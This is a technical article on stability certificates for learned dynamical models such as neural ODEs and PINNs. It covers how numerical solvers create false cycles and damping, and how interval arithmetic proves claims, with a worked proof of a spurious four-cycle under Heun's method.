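# Verified Guarantees for Learned Dynamical Models: What Stability Certificates Can and Cannot Show in Safety Certification

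## Learned dynamical models and the meaning of stability

A learned dynamical model is a computer model, fitted to data or to an equation, that describes how the state of a system changes over time. The state might be the position of a surgical instrument, the temperature inside a battery or the current in a fusion plasma. Engineers have fitted simple linear models of this kind to measurements for decades, a practice called system identification. Neural networks now let them fit far more complicated behaviour, and some researchers propose using the resulting models in controllers, simulators and monitors on which people's safety depends.

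A learned dynamical model can match its test data closely and still be wrong when it runs for longer than the tests did or starts from an untested state. A stability certificate addresses these untested cases with a proof. It is an object, such as a function or a set of states, whose checked properties prove a stated claim about the model, such as that every motion starting in a certain region dies down to rest. A pendulum can illustrate the terms used in such claims.

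### Laws of motion and their solutions

A differential equation gives the rate at which a state changes. The state of a pendulum swinging in air consists of two numbers, its angle θ from the vertical and its angular speed ω, and they obey

dθ/dt = ω
dω/dt = −(g/L) sin θ − cω

where g is the strength of gravity, L the length of the rod and c the amount of friction. Writing x for the pair (θ, ω) shortens this to dx/dt = f(x). Once someone picks a starting angle and speed, the equation fixes everything that follows, and the resulting path through the possible states is a trajectory. An equilibrium is a state where f is zero, so that a system placed exactly there stays put. The pendulum has two of them: hanging straight down at rest, and balancing straight up at rest.

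A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) keeps the form dx/dt = f(x) but makes f a neural network, so nobody has to write down the gravity, length or friction. *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau et al., 2025) describes the usual training loop. A numerical solver runs the network forward in time from a recorded starting state, and training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the difference between the result and what the real system did. If an operator steers the system, the network also takes the control action as an input. The model can also include known physics. The plasma model in that paper gets much of its structure from energy and particle balances, and one of its networks can correct the standard formulas for how long the plasma holds its heat and particles by at most a quarter in either direction.

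A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, starts from an equation that somebody already knows. The network takes a time t and returns a state u(t). Tanaka and Yatabe (2026), in *Learn and Verify*, set out the standard recipe for an equation du/dt = f(t, u) with starting value a. Training minimises

(1/N) Σ [du/dt(tᵢ) − f(tᵢ, u(tᵢ))]² + λ [a − u(0)]²

over N randomly drawn times tᵢ. The first bracket is the residual, the amount by which the network's curve fails to obey the equation at that moment. The second penalises a wrong starting value, with λ setting its weight. The recipe needs no measurements at all.

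A neural ODE learns the pendulum's law of motion and can start from any angle and speed, while a PINN in this basic form learns only the swing that follows from one particular release. The neural ODE may learn the wrong law, such as one under which the pendulum never comes to rest. The PINN's training objective contains the right law, but its curve can drift from the true solution, and the formula above does not control the residual between the sampled times. Tanaka and Yatabe add that the PINN's accuracy varies from one training run to the next, because the initial weights and the sampled times are random.

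### What stability means

Stability is a claim about all starting states near an equilibrium and all later times. *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* (Harting, Johansson et al., 2026) gives the textbook definition. An equilibrium is stable if, for every distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that any trajectory starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, every trajectory that starts close enough converges to it. A frictionless pendulum nudged from its hanging position swings forever in a small arc, so that equilibrium is stable but not asymptotically stable. Friction makes it asymptotically stable. The upright equilibrium is neither, because even the slightest push sends the pendulum far away.

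An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that nearby trajectories approach over time. The hanging position of a pendulum with friction is one example. The steady swing of a pendulum clock is another, because the clockwork replaces the energy lost to friction and the pendulum settles into a repeating cycle.

The region of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of all starting states whose trajectories converge to it. For a pendulum with friction, if angles that differ by a full turn count as the same, the hanging equilibrium's region of attraction includes every state except the upright equilibrium and the rare states whose trajectories converge to the upright equilibrium. For a learned model, the region may be much smaller and have an irregular shape.

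An invariant set is a set that no trajectory leaves once inside it. For a pendulum with friction, the states with less energy than the upright balance form such a set. Friction can only lower the energy, so a pendulum that starts in this set can never go over the top. Invariance does not require convergence, and it is often more useful than convergence for safety. A battery's operator may not care whether the temperature settles, as long as it stays within the permitted range.

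A model does not automatically inherit any of these properties from the physical system it represents. Harting and colleagues state that a network trained on data from a system with a stable equilibrium is not guaranteed to inherit that stability. Good test accuracy does not provide the guarantee either. Suppose the true law is dx/dt = −0.01x and the learned law is dx/dt = +0.01x, with time in seconds. Starting from 1, the true state after one second is 0.990 and the predicted state is 1.010, a difference of two per cent, which would pass many tests. After 500 seconds, the true state has fallen to 0.007 and the prediction has grown to 148. The learned coefficient is off by only 0.02, but it has the wrong sign, and the sign determines whether the state decays to zero or grows without bound.

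### The flow and the solver map

The definitions above concern the exact motion under the equation. Mathematicians call it the flow: the rule that takes a starting state and a time and returns the exact state at that time. A computer can rarely evaluate the flow of a nonlinear equation. It runs a numerical method that advances in steps of some length h, and the rule that takes the state before a step to the state after it is the solver map. The simplest is Euler's method, which follows the current rate of change in a straight line:

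next state = x + h f(x)

The flow and the solver map can differ in stability even though they share the same f. For example, small swings of a pendulum one metre long with light friction (c = 0.1 per second) shrink by about five per cent each second under the flow. Under Euler's method, each step of h seconds multiplies the size of a small swing by roughly √(1 − 0.1h + 9.81h²), which is less than 1 only when h is below about 0.01. With h = 0.05, the computed swings grow by about a fifth every second, so the hanging position is unstable for the solver map although it is asymptotically stable for the flow.

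A shorter step or a better method fixes this case, but a proof about f does not by itself establish anything about the program that runs on the machine, and training a neural ODE already involves a solver. Rychlik (2026), in *The Evolution of Computer-Assisted Proof in Analysis*, warns users of neural ODEs and PINNs that step size can change the kind of long-run behaviour they see, not merely its accuracy.

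### Test runs, statistical bounds and proofs

Suppose someone claims that a modelled pendulum, released from any angle within 30 degrees and at any speed below a stated limit, never swings beyond 40 degrees. The obvious check is to run the model from many such states. A single run that passes 40 degrees disproves the claim, but a thousand runs that stay within 40 degrees don't prove it, because the states between them remain untested. The verification software in *TNODEV* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026) therefore uses test runs to look for counterexamples. It first tries the corners, the centre and some random points of the starting region, and stops if any trajectory breaks the requirement. If none does, it begins the verification itself.

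Test runs are also limited by the recorded data they use. SINTEF's *What does it take to bring physics informed machine learning to industry* points out that industrial measurements usually come from normal operation and contain few rare events. Wang and colleagues checked their plasma model on 131 recorded pulses held back from training. For most of the key quantities, the errors stayed within tens of per cent in 95 per cent of cases but could be large in the worst five per cent, which a safety argument has to deal with.

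Statistical bounds provide more assurance than a list of successful runs. Sayed and colleagues describe two methods for computing them for neural ODEs, Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability (2021) and its successor GoTube (2022). Both combine sampled trajectories with a limit on how fast neighbouring trajectories can separate, and both return a set that contains every trajectory at a confidence level the user chooses. Sayed and colleagues consider this suitable for monitoring a running system but not for safety-critical systems, where they regard any non-zero chance of missing an unsafe behaviour as unacceptable. Taken literally, that standard would also rule out most hardware, since engineers accept small failure rates in physical components. A narrower and stronger objection is that the confidence level describes how often the sampling procedure yields a correct set. When the procedure fails,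 its output doesn't show which states the set has missed or how dangerous they are.

A proof covers every state in the starting region at once. The software computes an enclosure, a set guaranteed to contain every state the trajectories can reach, usually with interval arithmetic or a related technique that calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If the enclosure lies inside the permitted range, then so does every trajectory, including those that nobody simulated. A method is sound if it never reports a false claim as proved. Soundness makes the enclosure larger than the set of states actually reached, so the method may fail to prove a true claim. The software of Sayed and colleagues then returns "unknown", which an engineer should read as missing evidence, not as a finding of danger.

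### Where these models are in use

Published safety-related uses are mostly experiments and proposals. The closest to working equipment is Wang and colleagues' model of the plasma in a tokamak, a fusion device that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. Shutting the plasma down too abruptly can damage the machine. The team trained the model on 311 past shutdowns at TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland, but only five of these were from the high-performance conditions of interest. They used the model offline to plan safer shutdowns, then programmed the plans into the control system by hand. On the last day of experiments, all four shutdowns reached the target current, two of them at a plasma current 20 per cent higher than in the original experiments. The whole campaign had nine shutdowns, and Wang and colleagues urge caution about the statistics.

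In surgical robotics, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, place a neural ODE inside a safety filter. A separate policy proposes each movement of the instrument. The filter uses the neural ODE to predict where the movement leads, and changes it as little as possible to keep the instrument out of a forbidden zone. In tests of one policy on a da Vinci Research Kit, a laboratory version of a commercial surgical robot, the instrument entered the zone in all ten trials without the filter and in none with it. In simulation, the filter also kept the instrument out of the zone with this policy, but with other policies the instrument still entered it in up to 18 per cent of runs. Hu and colleagues also prove that the filter keeps the robot safe, provided that the neural ODE's error stays below a bound. They take that bound from the largest error observed in trajectories, so the guarantee depends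 on a test result.

The PINN examples are further from deployment. *Acceleration of Modelling with Physics Informed Learning* (2026) proposes a PINN for real-time thermal monitoring of batteries. It estimates a battery's core temperature under the current profile of a hybrid car's driving cycle, with a maximum error below 0.45 °C. *Dynamic Resilience Assessment of Power Systems With Data Center Load Events* (2026) proposes another to predict how an electricity grid behaves after a disturbance. The paper measures the PINN's accuracy against a numerical solver on a standard 33-node test network, not against a real grid.

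None of the four was in routine service. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a review of models that track the condition of equipment, found that the literature largely does not address deployment requirements, and that nobody had studied how to maintain such a model once conditions drift. Abdelrahman Sayed Sayed, *TNODEV*'s lead author, gave one reason for the lack of use in an AIhub interview, *Formal verification for safety evaluation of autonomous vehicles* (2026). He said that none of the operators of safety-critical robots he had dealt with would adopt even small AI functions. His account is limited to his own contacts, but it fits the published record. Certificates are partly an attempt to persuade those operators.

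### Four questions for any certificate

A correct certificate can prove a different property from the one its reader had in mind. The reader can determine what it proves by asking four questions.

1. Which object is it about: the flow, the solver map or the physical system? The pendulum computed with steps of 0.05 seconds is unstable although the flow is stable, and a real pendulum may have friction that neither describes correctly.

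2. Over which states does it hold? A proof for releases within 30 degrees gives no information about a release from 31.

3. For how long? An enclosure of all trajectories over ten seconds leaves the eleventh open. An invariant set or a proof of asymptotic stability covers all future time.

4. What checked it? Harting and colleagues note that several methods for learning a stability proof together with a model enforce the required condition only at a finite set of points, so a separate verification step has to cover the states in between. Even a check over a whole region depends on how the software handles rounding errors, and on whether the program contains mistakes of its own.

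## How a numerical solver can give a stable model false behaviour

A solver error can be obvious, as when a computed pendulum swings higher every second, but it can also look like real behaviour. The computed state may stay within reasonable limits and settle into a rhythm that the equation does not have. Rychlik built a small example of this using equations he wrote by hand, without a neural network, so it shows what a solver can do to a correct law of motion. In trained networks, the solver can also distort the law itself.

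### A false cycle in a stable equation

The state in Rychlik's example has two components:

dx₁/dt = −2x₁ − x₁²/(1 + x₂⁴)
dx₂/dt = −30x₂ − x₂²/(1 + x₁⁴)

If x₁ and x₂ both start positive, every term on the right-hand side is negative and both components decay to zero, x₁ at least as fast as e^(−2t) and x₂ at least as fast as e^(−30t). Engineers call such a system stiff because one part of the state changes much faster than another, and the fast part limits the solver's step size even after it has decayed.

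Rychlik solves the system with Heun's method, a common refinement of Euler's. It takes a trial Euler step to a point p, evaluates the rate of change there, and then moves from the original state at the average of the two rates:

p = x + h f(x)
next state = x + (h/2) [f(x) + f(p)]

Near the origin the squared terms are negligible, and each component obeys dx/dt = λx, with λ equal to −2 or −30. The trial point is then (1 + hλ)x. Writing z for hλ, the full step gives

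next state = x + (z/2) [x + (1 + z)x] = (1 + z + z²/2) x

The factor R(z) = 1 + z + z²/2 is the method's stability function. A small component dies away only if R(z) lies between −1 and 1. With Rychlik's step of h = 0.1, the two components have

R(−0.2) = 1 − 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.82
R(−3) = 1 − 3 + 4.5 = 2.5

Over one step, the exact solution multiplies a small x₂ by about 0.05, while the solver map multiplies it by 2.5. This happens because the trial step overshoots zero and lands at −2x₂, where the rate of change is +60x₂. Averaging this with the initial rate of −30x₂ gives +15x₂, which moves the state away from zero. From the starting point (1, 1), the first Heun step takes x₂ to 2.39, while the exact value falls below 0.05.

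The squared terms eventually stop the growth. Meanwhile x₁ shrinks by at least 18 per cent at every step, so the computed state soon lies very close to the x₂-axis, and the map on that axis determines the long-run behaviour. Setting x₁ = 0 and writing x for x₂ gives f(x) = −30x − x², and so

p = −2x − x²/10
f(p) = 60x − x² − 2x³/5 − x⁴/100
g(x) = x + (1/20) [f(x) + f(p)] = 2.5x − x²/10 − x³/50 − x⁴/2000

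Applying g repeatedly leads to a cycle through 4.61, 7.21, 3.97 and 6.97. The slopes of g at these four points multiply to about 0.46, so a small deviation shrinks by more than half each time around the cycle. The cycle is a spurious attractor, meaning it attracts computed trajectories but does not exist in the equation. Rychlik's proof that it attracts every starting state in a box around (1, 1) relies on interval arithmetic, which the next section explains. An engineer who had only the output would see a bounded, regular oscillation and might well take it for a property of the system.

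### Period doubling and chaos

The number four depends on how stiff the equation is. Suppose the constant 30 becomes an adjustable stiffness and the step stays at 0.1. Below a stiffness of 20, the origin attracts nearby computed states, as it should. Above 20, it repels them, and they settle on a false constant value. Above about 28.3, each step overshoots that value by more than the previous error, so the computed state moves away from it and alternates between two values, a change called period doubling. As stiffness increases, further doublings give cycles of four, eight and more at ever closer stiffness values, until the motion becomes chaotic, meaning that it never repeats and tiny differences between starting states grow quickly.

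*On unconventional discretisations* (2026) describes the same sequence for a scheme from the Runge–Kutta family, which includes Heun's method, applied to the logistic equation of population growth. A change of variables turns that equation into Rychlik's equation on the x₂-axis. In Rychlik's units, the paper's results show apparent chaos starting just below a stiffness of 34, so raising the stiffness by about 13 per cent turns a regular false rhythm into an irregular one.

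### Shorter steps and implicit solvers

In this example, the step of 0.1 is too large, and a small enough step removes the false behaviour. R(z) stays between −1 and 1 whenever z lies between −2 and 0, so any step below 2/30, about 0.067, makes the origin attracting again. With h = 0.06, z is −1.8 and R is 0.82.

An implicit solver works too. It uses the rate of change at the end of the step, and so has to solve an equation to find the new state. The simplest is implicit Euler, with

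next state = x + h f(next state)

The method's stability function is 1/(1 − z), which equals 0.25 at z = −3. For positive starting states, the method cuts x₂ to a quarter of its previous value or less at every step, even with h = 0.1.

However, choosing the shorter step requires knowing the number 30. This number is visible in Rychlik's equations, but in a neural ODE the corresponding number depends on all the network's weights and can differ from one state to the next. It also varies in Rychlik's system, where the local rate on the x₂-axis is −30 − 2x₂, which is −80 at x₂ = 25. From that point, the supposedly safe step of 0.06 sends the computed state to about −64 and then past −1,000, while the exact solution decays to zero.

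Checking the stability function at the equilibrium can also fail for a more accurate method. *Nonlinear Behaviour of Time-Stepping Algorithms for Initial Value Problems* (1995) compares several solvers on a nonlinear test equation. A second-order explicit method produced only the true solution below the linear stability limit, but a fourth-order version produced spurious solutions well below it. A third solver, of a type that damps every decaying linear equation at any step size, produced no spurious solutions in the range tested.

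*Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026) proves that, for any desired accuracy over a finite period, there is a neural ODE that achieves it when simulated with any step size below some threshold. The threshold depends on the network, so an engineer cannot safely fix the step size before training. The theorem does not cover behaviour after the period ends.

Adaptive solvers, which estimate their own error and shorten the step when the error grows, would probably avoid Rychlik's false cycle at any reasonable tolerance. However, *Training Neural ODEs Using Fully Discretized Simultaneous Optimization* (2025) notes that they add computation and may still behave unpredictably on unseen data. *Global Convergence in Neural ODEs* (2025) found that adaptive solvers' computing time rose markedly with the width of the network, and recommends fixed steps where computing time matters. A controller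 with a deadline every few milliseconds has a similar reason to use fixed steps.

### Networks that fit only their training solver

Training compares the solver's output with the data, so it can produce a model whose solver output is accurate even though its law of motion is wrong. Krishnapriyan, Queiruga and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Continuous Models for Continuous Physics*, showed this with a frictionless oscillator, dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x, sampled every 0.1 seconds. Their linear model could have represented the law exactly. When they trained the model with Euler's method, the error was very low at a step of 0.1 and rose sharply at every other step size, including shorter ones that should have been more accurate.

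Euler's method makes frictionless swings grow, so a model that fits the data exactly must include damping that the oscillator does not have, at a rate of (1 − cos 0.1)/0.1, or about 0.05 per second. At the step size used in training, the solver's growth and the model's damping cancel. At a much shorter step, the growth almost disappears but the damping remains, so the swings lose nearly two-thirds of their size in 20 seconds.

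Krishnapriyan and colleagues turned the effect into a convergence test, which runs the trained model at ever shorter steps and checks that its error settles at or near the level seen at the training step. They applied it to a pendulum, a predator–prey model, a stiff formulation of the pendulum and a fluid flow. In all four cases, the networks trained with Euler's method failed and those trained with RK4, the classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, passed. The test takes little computation and is worth running, but a pass shows only that the network has learned some continuous law, which may not be the right one. The experiments also did not include chaotic or extremely stiff systems.

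Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020) had already found the same dependence in classifiers, in *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?* (later retitled *ResNet After All?*). These neural ODEs move each input through a state space for a fixed time, and a final layer assigns a label based on where it ends up. The team trained the models with Euler's method and RK4 at many step sizes, on two synthetic tasks and two standard image collections, and then changed the solver. Accuracy with the training solver showed no clear dependence on step size, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. But the accuracy of models trained with coarse steps fell sharply when they were run with a more precise solver.

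The drop disappeared once the training step was below a critical size, which differed between tasks. With Euler's method, the threshold was between 9 and 16 network evaluations per input for handwritten digits, and between 65 and 129 for a synthetic task with concentric spheres. Adaptive solvers showed a similar transition, which depended on their error tolerance.

In one of the synthetic tasks, a particle rolls with friction into one of three valleys, and the model must predict which one. The true motion has an attractor at the bottom of each valley. The learned law lacked these attractors and simply pushed the three groups of particles towards different regions. That was enough to produce correct labels, but running the model for longer would not show where a particle comes to rest.

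Changing the step size tests only the states somebody tries. *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2025) gives a proof instead, for the simplest case of a single Euler step of length one. The exact state and the Euler step differ by ½ f′(x) f(x), evaluated at some unknown point on the exact trajectory. Bounding this expression over every state the trajectories can visit gives a margin. If a computed set of outputs for the flow stays within the safe limits after being widened by this margin, the Euler step is also safe. Likewise, the flow is safe if a computed set of outputs for the Euler step stays within the limits after the same widening.

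Stiffness makes the margin wide. In Rychlik's fast direction, with time rescaled so that one step of 0.1 has length one, the margin reaches 4.5 times the starting value, although the true difference is about 2.05 times that value. The result also applies to only one step, but a false cycle takes many steps.

### False damping and false growth

Lu and Tsai (2025), in *Artifacts of Numerical Integration in Learning Dynamical Systems*, generalise the oscillator calculation. If the true law is dz/dt = λz and the data have no noise, a perfect fit gives a learned rate λ̂ that satisfies

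R(hλ̂) = e^(hλ)

where R is the stability function of the training solver. For an oscillation λ is a complex number, and its real part is the rate at which the swings grow or shrink. Lu and Tsai trained networks on a very lightly damped pendulum, with a friction coefficient of 0.02 and one snapshot every 0.1 seconds for ten seconds. Inserting its small swings into the formula gives the following rates.

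| Training solver | R(z) | Learned growth rate per second (true rate −0.010) |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 1 + z | −0.50 |
| Implicit Euler | 1/(1 − z) | +0.48 |
| Implicit midpoint | (1 + z/2)/(1 − z/2) | −0.010 |
| RK4 | 1 + z + z²/2 + z³/6 + z⁴/24 | −0.010 |

The trained networks agreed with the first three rows. Explicit Euler led to far too much damping and implicit Euler to much larger swings. The implicit midpoint rule, which uses the rate of change halfway between the old and new states, came closest to the truth. Implicit Euler fixes Rychlik's example when it simulates a known law. But its strong artificial damping lets a growing law fit decaying data, and Lu and Tsai rank it as the worst choice for learning an unknown law.

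The RK4 result is harder to explain. Lu and Tsai show a network trained with RK4 that fits the pendulum data closely, but whose swings grow when it is run with a very fine solver. They attribute this to the shape of RK4's stability region, which allows growing laws to fit decaying data. But by the formula, the learned rate should be almost exactly right at this step size, so the solver alone is probably not the cause. They also point out that fitting one trajectory leaves the network's derivatives undetermined. Since the true decay rate is only 0.01 per second, a small error can turn decay into growth. This explanation would also reconcile the result with the RK4 networks of Krishnapriyan and colleagues, since a model can pass a convergence test and still have slightly wrong damping.

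Shorter steps help in some cases, but Lu and Tsai warn that they are not a general remedy. When they used implicit Euler to estimate a diffusion coefficient whose true value was 0.01, a step of 0.01 gave −0.0100, which has the wrong sign, and a step of 0.001 gave 0.0080. For the pendulum, their approximation implies that the false growth under implicit Euler ends only at steps below about 0.002 seconds, a fiftieth of the interval between snapshots. In the predator–prey experiments, the trajectories of networks trained with implicit Euler still spiralled outwards with steps a tenth as long.

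Even the implicit midpoint rule, the recommended default, did not prevent a false attractor. In the predator–prey model, every starting state has its own closed orbit. The network reproduced the orbit it was trained on, but trajectories from other starting states spiralled towards that orbit. The error is in the learned law, so a better solver at run time would still reproduce the false attractor.

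Not every study finds an effect. *Global Convergence in Neural ODEs* reports that the choice of solver made no significant difference to training in a simple setting, and cautions that stiff or unstable systems may behave differently. Nor is the solver the only source of long-run failure. Janvier, Salomon and Meunier (2026), in *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations*, compared networks that shared the same solver and step, and found that those trained on very short stretches of trajectory produced exploding predictions. They bound the distance between the true and learned trajectories after time t by

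(ε/L) (e^(Lt) − 1)

where ε is the largest error in the learned rate of change and L limits how strongly that rate can vary between neighbouring states. With ε = 0.001 and L = 2, the bound is 0.003 after one second and more than 200,000 after ten. The real error may be far smaller, but a low ε by itself cannot rule out a large one. Training the network to match the derivatives of the true law as well made long runs more stable in their experiments, though without a guarantee.

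### Periodic orbits in trained controllers

Unwanted cycles also occur when the equations of motion are known and only the controller is learned. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) studies controllers for swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there. Some were deep neural networks, and others were short formulas, which engineers often prefer for critical uses because people can read them. Training used a variant of Euler's method with a step of 0.05 seconds. The score penalised distance from the upright position, and the best possible score was zero.

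One published formula averaged −150 in the training simulator, about the same as a deep network's −149. Under ordinary Euler with the same step, the formula averaged −703 and the network −138. Cyranka and colleagues used interval arithmetic to prove that the formula has periodic orbits that never approach the upright position. These orbits exist under both solvers at steps from 0.01 down to 0.001 seconds. The smallest step is a fiftieth of the training step, so the orbits probably belong to the underlying equations. If so, the coarse training solver made an unreliable controller look stable, the opposite of its effect in Rychlik's example.

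The problem sometimes appeared even without a change of solver. For one of its own formulas, the team proved that a periodic orbit exists in the same simulator and at the same step size used for training, where the formula's average score was −207. The team's search for bad starting states also found a 1,000-step run, with a formula of the same complexity, that scored −9,870, which is what a pendulum would score by hanging straight down throughout.

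The deep networks did better but still showed some of this behaviour. On a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, a deep network's average score was nearly the same with both solvers, at about 381 and 383. The team still proved that it has periodic orbits, which they describe as small oscillations around balance. With a step size half that used in training, their search found a far worse run, which totalled −396,075 over 2,000 steps on a measure that also penalises speed. They could not turn that total into a proven bound because the intervals grew too wide over repeated passes through the large network.

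## How interval arithmetic proves a claim about every point in a region

A simulation cannot prove that Rychlik's false cycle exists, because the computer rounds its numbers. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range guaranteed to contain it, so it accounts for both the rounding errors and the untested states.

### Calculating with ranges

An interval [a, b] is the set of all numbers from a to b. Addition works end by end. Subtraction crosses the ends, because the smallest possible difference comes from taking the largest number away from the smallest:

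[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

To multiply [a, b] by [c, d], the program computes ac, ad, bc and bd and keeps the smallest and largest as the new endpoints. To divide by [c, d], it multiplies by [1/d, 1/c], which works only if [c, d] does not contain zero. Interval libraries also supply versions of functions such as the exponential and sine. These rules are enough to evaluate most neural networks, since each layer multiplies, adds and then applies a fixed function.

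Interval software must also account for rounding. A computer can store 1/4 exactly but not 1/10, whose binary expansion never ends (Alonso Mozo, Hénot and Lappicy, 2025, *A Practical Guide to Rigorously Locate Periodic Orbits in Discrete Dynamics*). The step length of 0.1 in Rychlik's example is therefore slightly wrong before the calculation begins. Interval software instead stores two machine numbers, one just below 0.1 and one just above. After every operation it rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the interval grows slightly but still contains the true value. This is called directed rounding, and IEEE 754, the usual standard for computer arithmetic, supports it.

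For any number x in the starting interval, the first operation produces a number inside the first computed interval, the second operation turns that number into one inside the second interval, and so on to the end of the formula. The last interval therefore contains the formula's exact value for every x in the starting interval, which makes the result a proof.

The false cycle offers a test case. On the x₂-axis, Rychlik's solver map is

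g(x) = 2.5x − x²/10 − x³/50 − x⁴/2000

Suppose the claim is that g(x) is greater than 6 for every x in J = [4.5, 4.8]. With outward rounding to three decimals, 2.5x lies in [11.25, 12], x²/10 in [2.025, 2.304], x³/50 in [1.822, 2.212] and x⁴/2000 in [0.205, 0.266]. Subtracting the last three intervals from the first gives [6.468, 7.948], which proves the claim. g(x) is also greater than 7 on J, but this calculation cannot prove it because its lower bound is only 6.468.

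### Why enclosures come out too wide

On J, the function g rises from 7.197 at x = 4.5 to a peak just below 7.221 near x = 4.73, then falls slightly. The enclosure above is about 60 times as wide as this true range.

This is caused by the dependency problem and has almost nothing to do with rounding. *Verified Real Number Calculations* (2007) illustrates the problem with the expression 2x − x for x in [0, 1]. The interval rules give [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2], although the expression equals x and its range is [0, 1]. The rules treat the two occurrences of x as if they could take different values. In the same way, the lower bound of 6.468 combines 2.5 × 4.5 with the second, third and fourth powers of 4.8, and no single x produces that combination.

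Rewriting the formula can help. Xu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *A Dataset of Nonlinear Equations for Subdivision*, describe two standard ways to do it. The first nests the powers, so that g becomes x(2.5 − x(0.1 + x(0.02 + x/2000))), which needs fewer operations. The second is the mean value form. If m is the midpoint of an interval X, then for every x in X

g(x) lies in g(m) + g′(X) (X − m)

where g′(X) is an enclosure of the slope of g over X. The slope is g′(x) = 2.5 − x/5 − 3x²/50 − x³/500, which on J lies in [−0.064, 0.203]. The midpoint is 4.65, g(4.65) is about 7.218, and X − m is [−0.15, 0.15]. The uncertainty in x now enters multiplied by a slope of at most 0.203, so the result can be off by only about 0.03 in either direction.

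The other remedy is subdivision, which cuts the interval into pieces, encloses the range of g on each piece and takes the union. Every enclosure in the following table is correct, and they differ only in how much they overestimate the range.

| Method | Enclosure of g on J | Width relative to the true range |
|---|---|---|
| Term by term | [6.468, 7.948] | about 60 |
| Nested powers | [6.767, 7.678] | about 40 |
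| Term by term on ten equal pieces | [7.128, 7.296] | about 7 |
| Mean value form | [7.187, 7.249] | about 2.6 |
| Mean value form on two halves | [7.195, 7.227] | about 1.3 |
| True range | [7.197, 7.221] | 1 |

Subdivision takes much more computation when the state has several components. Ten pieces in each direction make 100 boxes for a pendulum and a million for a system with six state variables. Programs can save work by cutting only where they have to. Tanaka and Yatabe do this when they check a PINN over time, cutting again only the intervals that fail the check. But a general shortcut is unlikely. According to *Real-number Computability from the Perspective of Computer Assisted Proofs in Analysis* (2017), finding the tightest enclosure is NP-hard even for polynomials in several variables, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. A neural network is also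 harder to bound tightly than g, because each input feeds every neuron in the first layer and so occurs many times.

### The wrapping effect

A second kind of overestimation appears when a program repeatedly applies a map to a set with two or more dimensions. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (Zhang and Yap, 2026) illustrates it with Ramon Moore's classic example. Under the equations dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x, a small square of starting states turns around the origin without changing size. Suppose that after every eighth of a revolution, a program replaces the turned square with the smallest upright box that contains it. Each box is √2 times as wide as the last, so a width of 0.1 becomes 1.6 after one revolution. After ten revolutions the box would be about a trillion times too wide, even without rounding errors.

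Intervals can grow very wide even when the system is stable. Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, computed a digital filter in which each value is 1.8 times the previous one minus 0.9 times the one before that, plus a bounded input. In ordinary simulation, the value settles near 14. In interval arithmetic, the width grew from 0.1 to about 10³³ in 100 steps. Subtracting one interval from another adds their widths, so the widths follow the same rule with a plus sign in place of the minus. In the long run, the widths more than double at each step, while true deviations shrink by about 5 per cent.

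The standard remedy, from Rudolf Lohner, is to describe the set in coordinates that turn with the motion, so that the program never has to draw a new upright box around a tilted one. Zhang and Yap tested the rotating square with and without Lohner-type coordinates, covering it to a tolerance of 0.02 each time. They needed 85 boxes at every eighth of a turn with these coordinates, while the number of boxes kept rising without them. According to Revol's analysis, the coordinates make the work per step grow with the cube of the number of state variables instead of the square.

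Rotating the coordinates does not help when the set bends. In another of Zhang and Yap's examples, the motion bends a straight line of starting states into a parabola, so any single box around it, tilted or not, includes states that no trajectory reaches. Zhang and Yap instead covered the parabola with small boxes, using 213 for a tolerance of 0.3 and 46,421 for a tolerance of 0.02.

### A proof of the false cycle

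On the x₂-axis the state is a single number. A one-dimensional interval has no corners, so wrapping does not arise, and the proof of the false cycle is short enough to check with a pocket calculator. The following calculation, which is not in Rychlik's paper, starts from J = [4.5, 4.8], applies g four times, and rounds every lower end down and every upper end up.

For positive x, the slope g′ falls steadily as x grows, so g has a single peak, near 4.73. g rises before the peak and falls after it, so its extreme values over any interval that excludes the peak are at the two ends. Only J contains the peak. On J, the curve lies below its tangent at 4.73, which is almost flat and has a height of about 7.22096, so g cannot exceed 7.221. Because g′ falls steadily, its absolute value is largest at one end of each interval.

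| Set | Enclosure | Largest size of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| J | [4.500, 4.800] | 0.203 |
| J₁, after one step | [7.197, 7.221] | 2.826 |
| J₂, after two steps | [3.948, 4.016] | 0.653 |
| J₃, after three steps | [6.959, 7.002] | 2.529 |
| J₄, after four steps | [4.534, 4.642] | |

J₄ lies inside J, so every state that starts in J is back in J after four steps. A state starting at 4.5 ends at least 0.034 higher than it started, and one starting at 4.8 ends at least 0.158 lower. Four steps of g form a continuous function, so some state between 4.5 and 4.8 returns exactly to where it started. J₁, J₂ and J₃ do not overlap J, so this state cannot return sooner. The solver map therefore has a cycle of exactly four states.

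The slopes show that the cycle attracts. By the chain rule, the slope of four steps together is the product of the four separate slopes, and

0.203 × 2.826 × 0.653 × 2.529 < 0.948

Any two states in J are therefore at least 5 per cent closer together after every four steps. This means J cannot contain two different states that each return to themselves after four steps, and every state in J converges to the one cycle. The bound on the product of the slopes is about twice the true value at the cycle, 0.46, because it combines the worst slope from each set.

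Term-by-term evaluation would have given intervals too wide for the proof. J₁ would be [6.468, 7.948] and J₂ would be [−2.19, 9.40], which contains both J and the true equilibrium at zero. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the margin of 0.034 at the lower end of J₄ is more than a trillion times the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic, so a real program running Heun's method from a state in J is also trapped.

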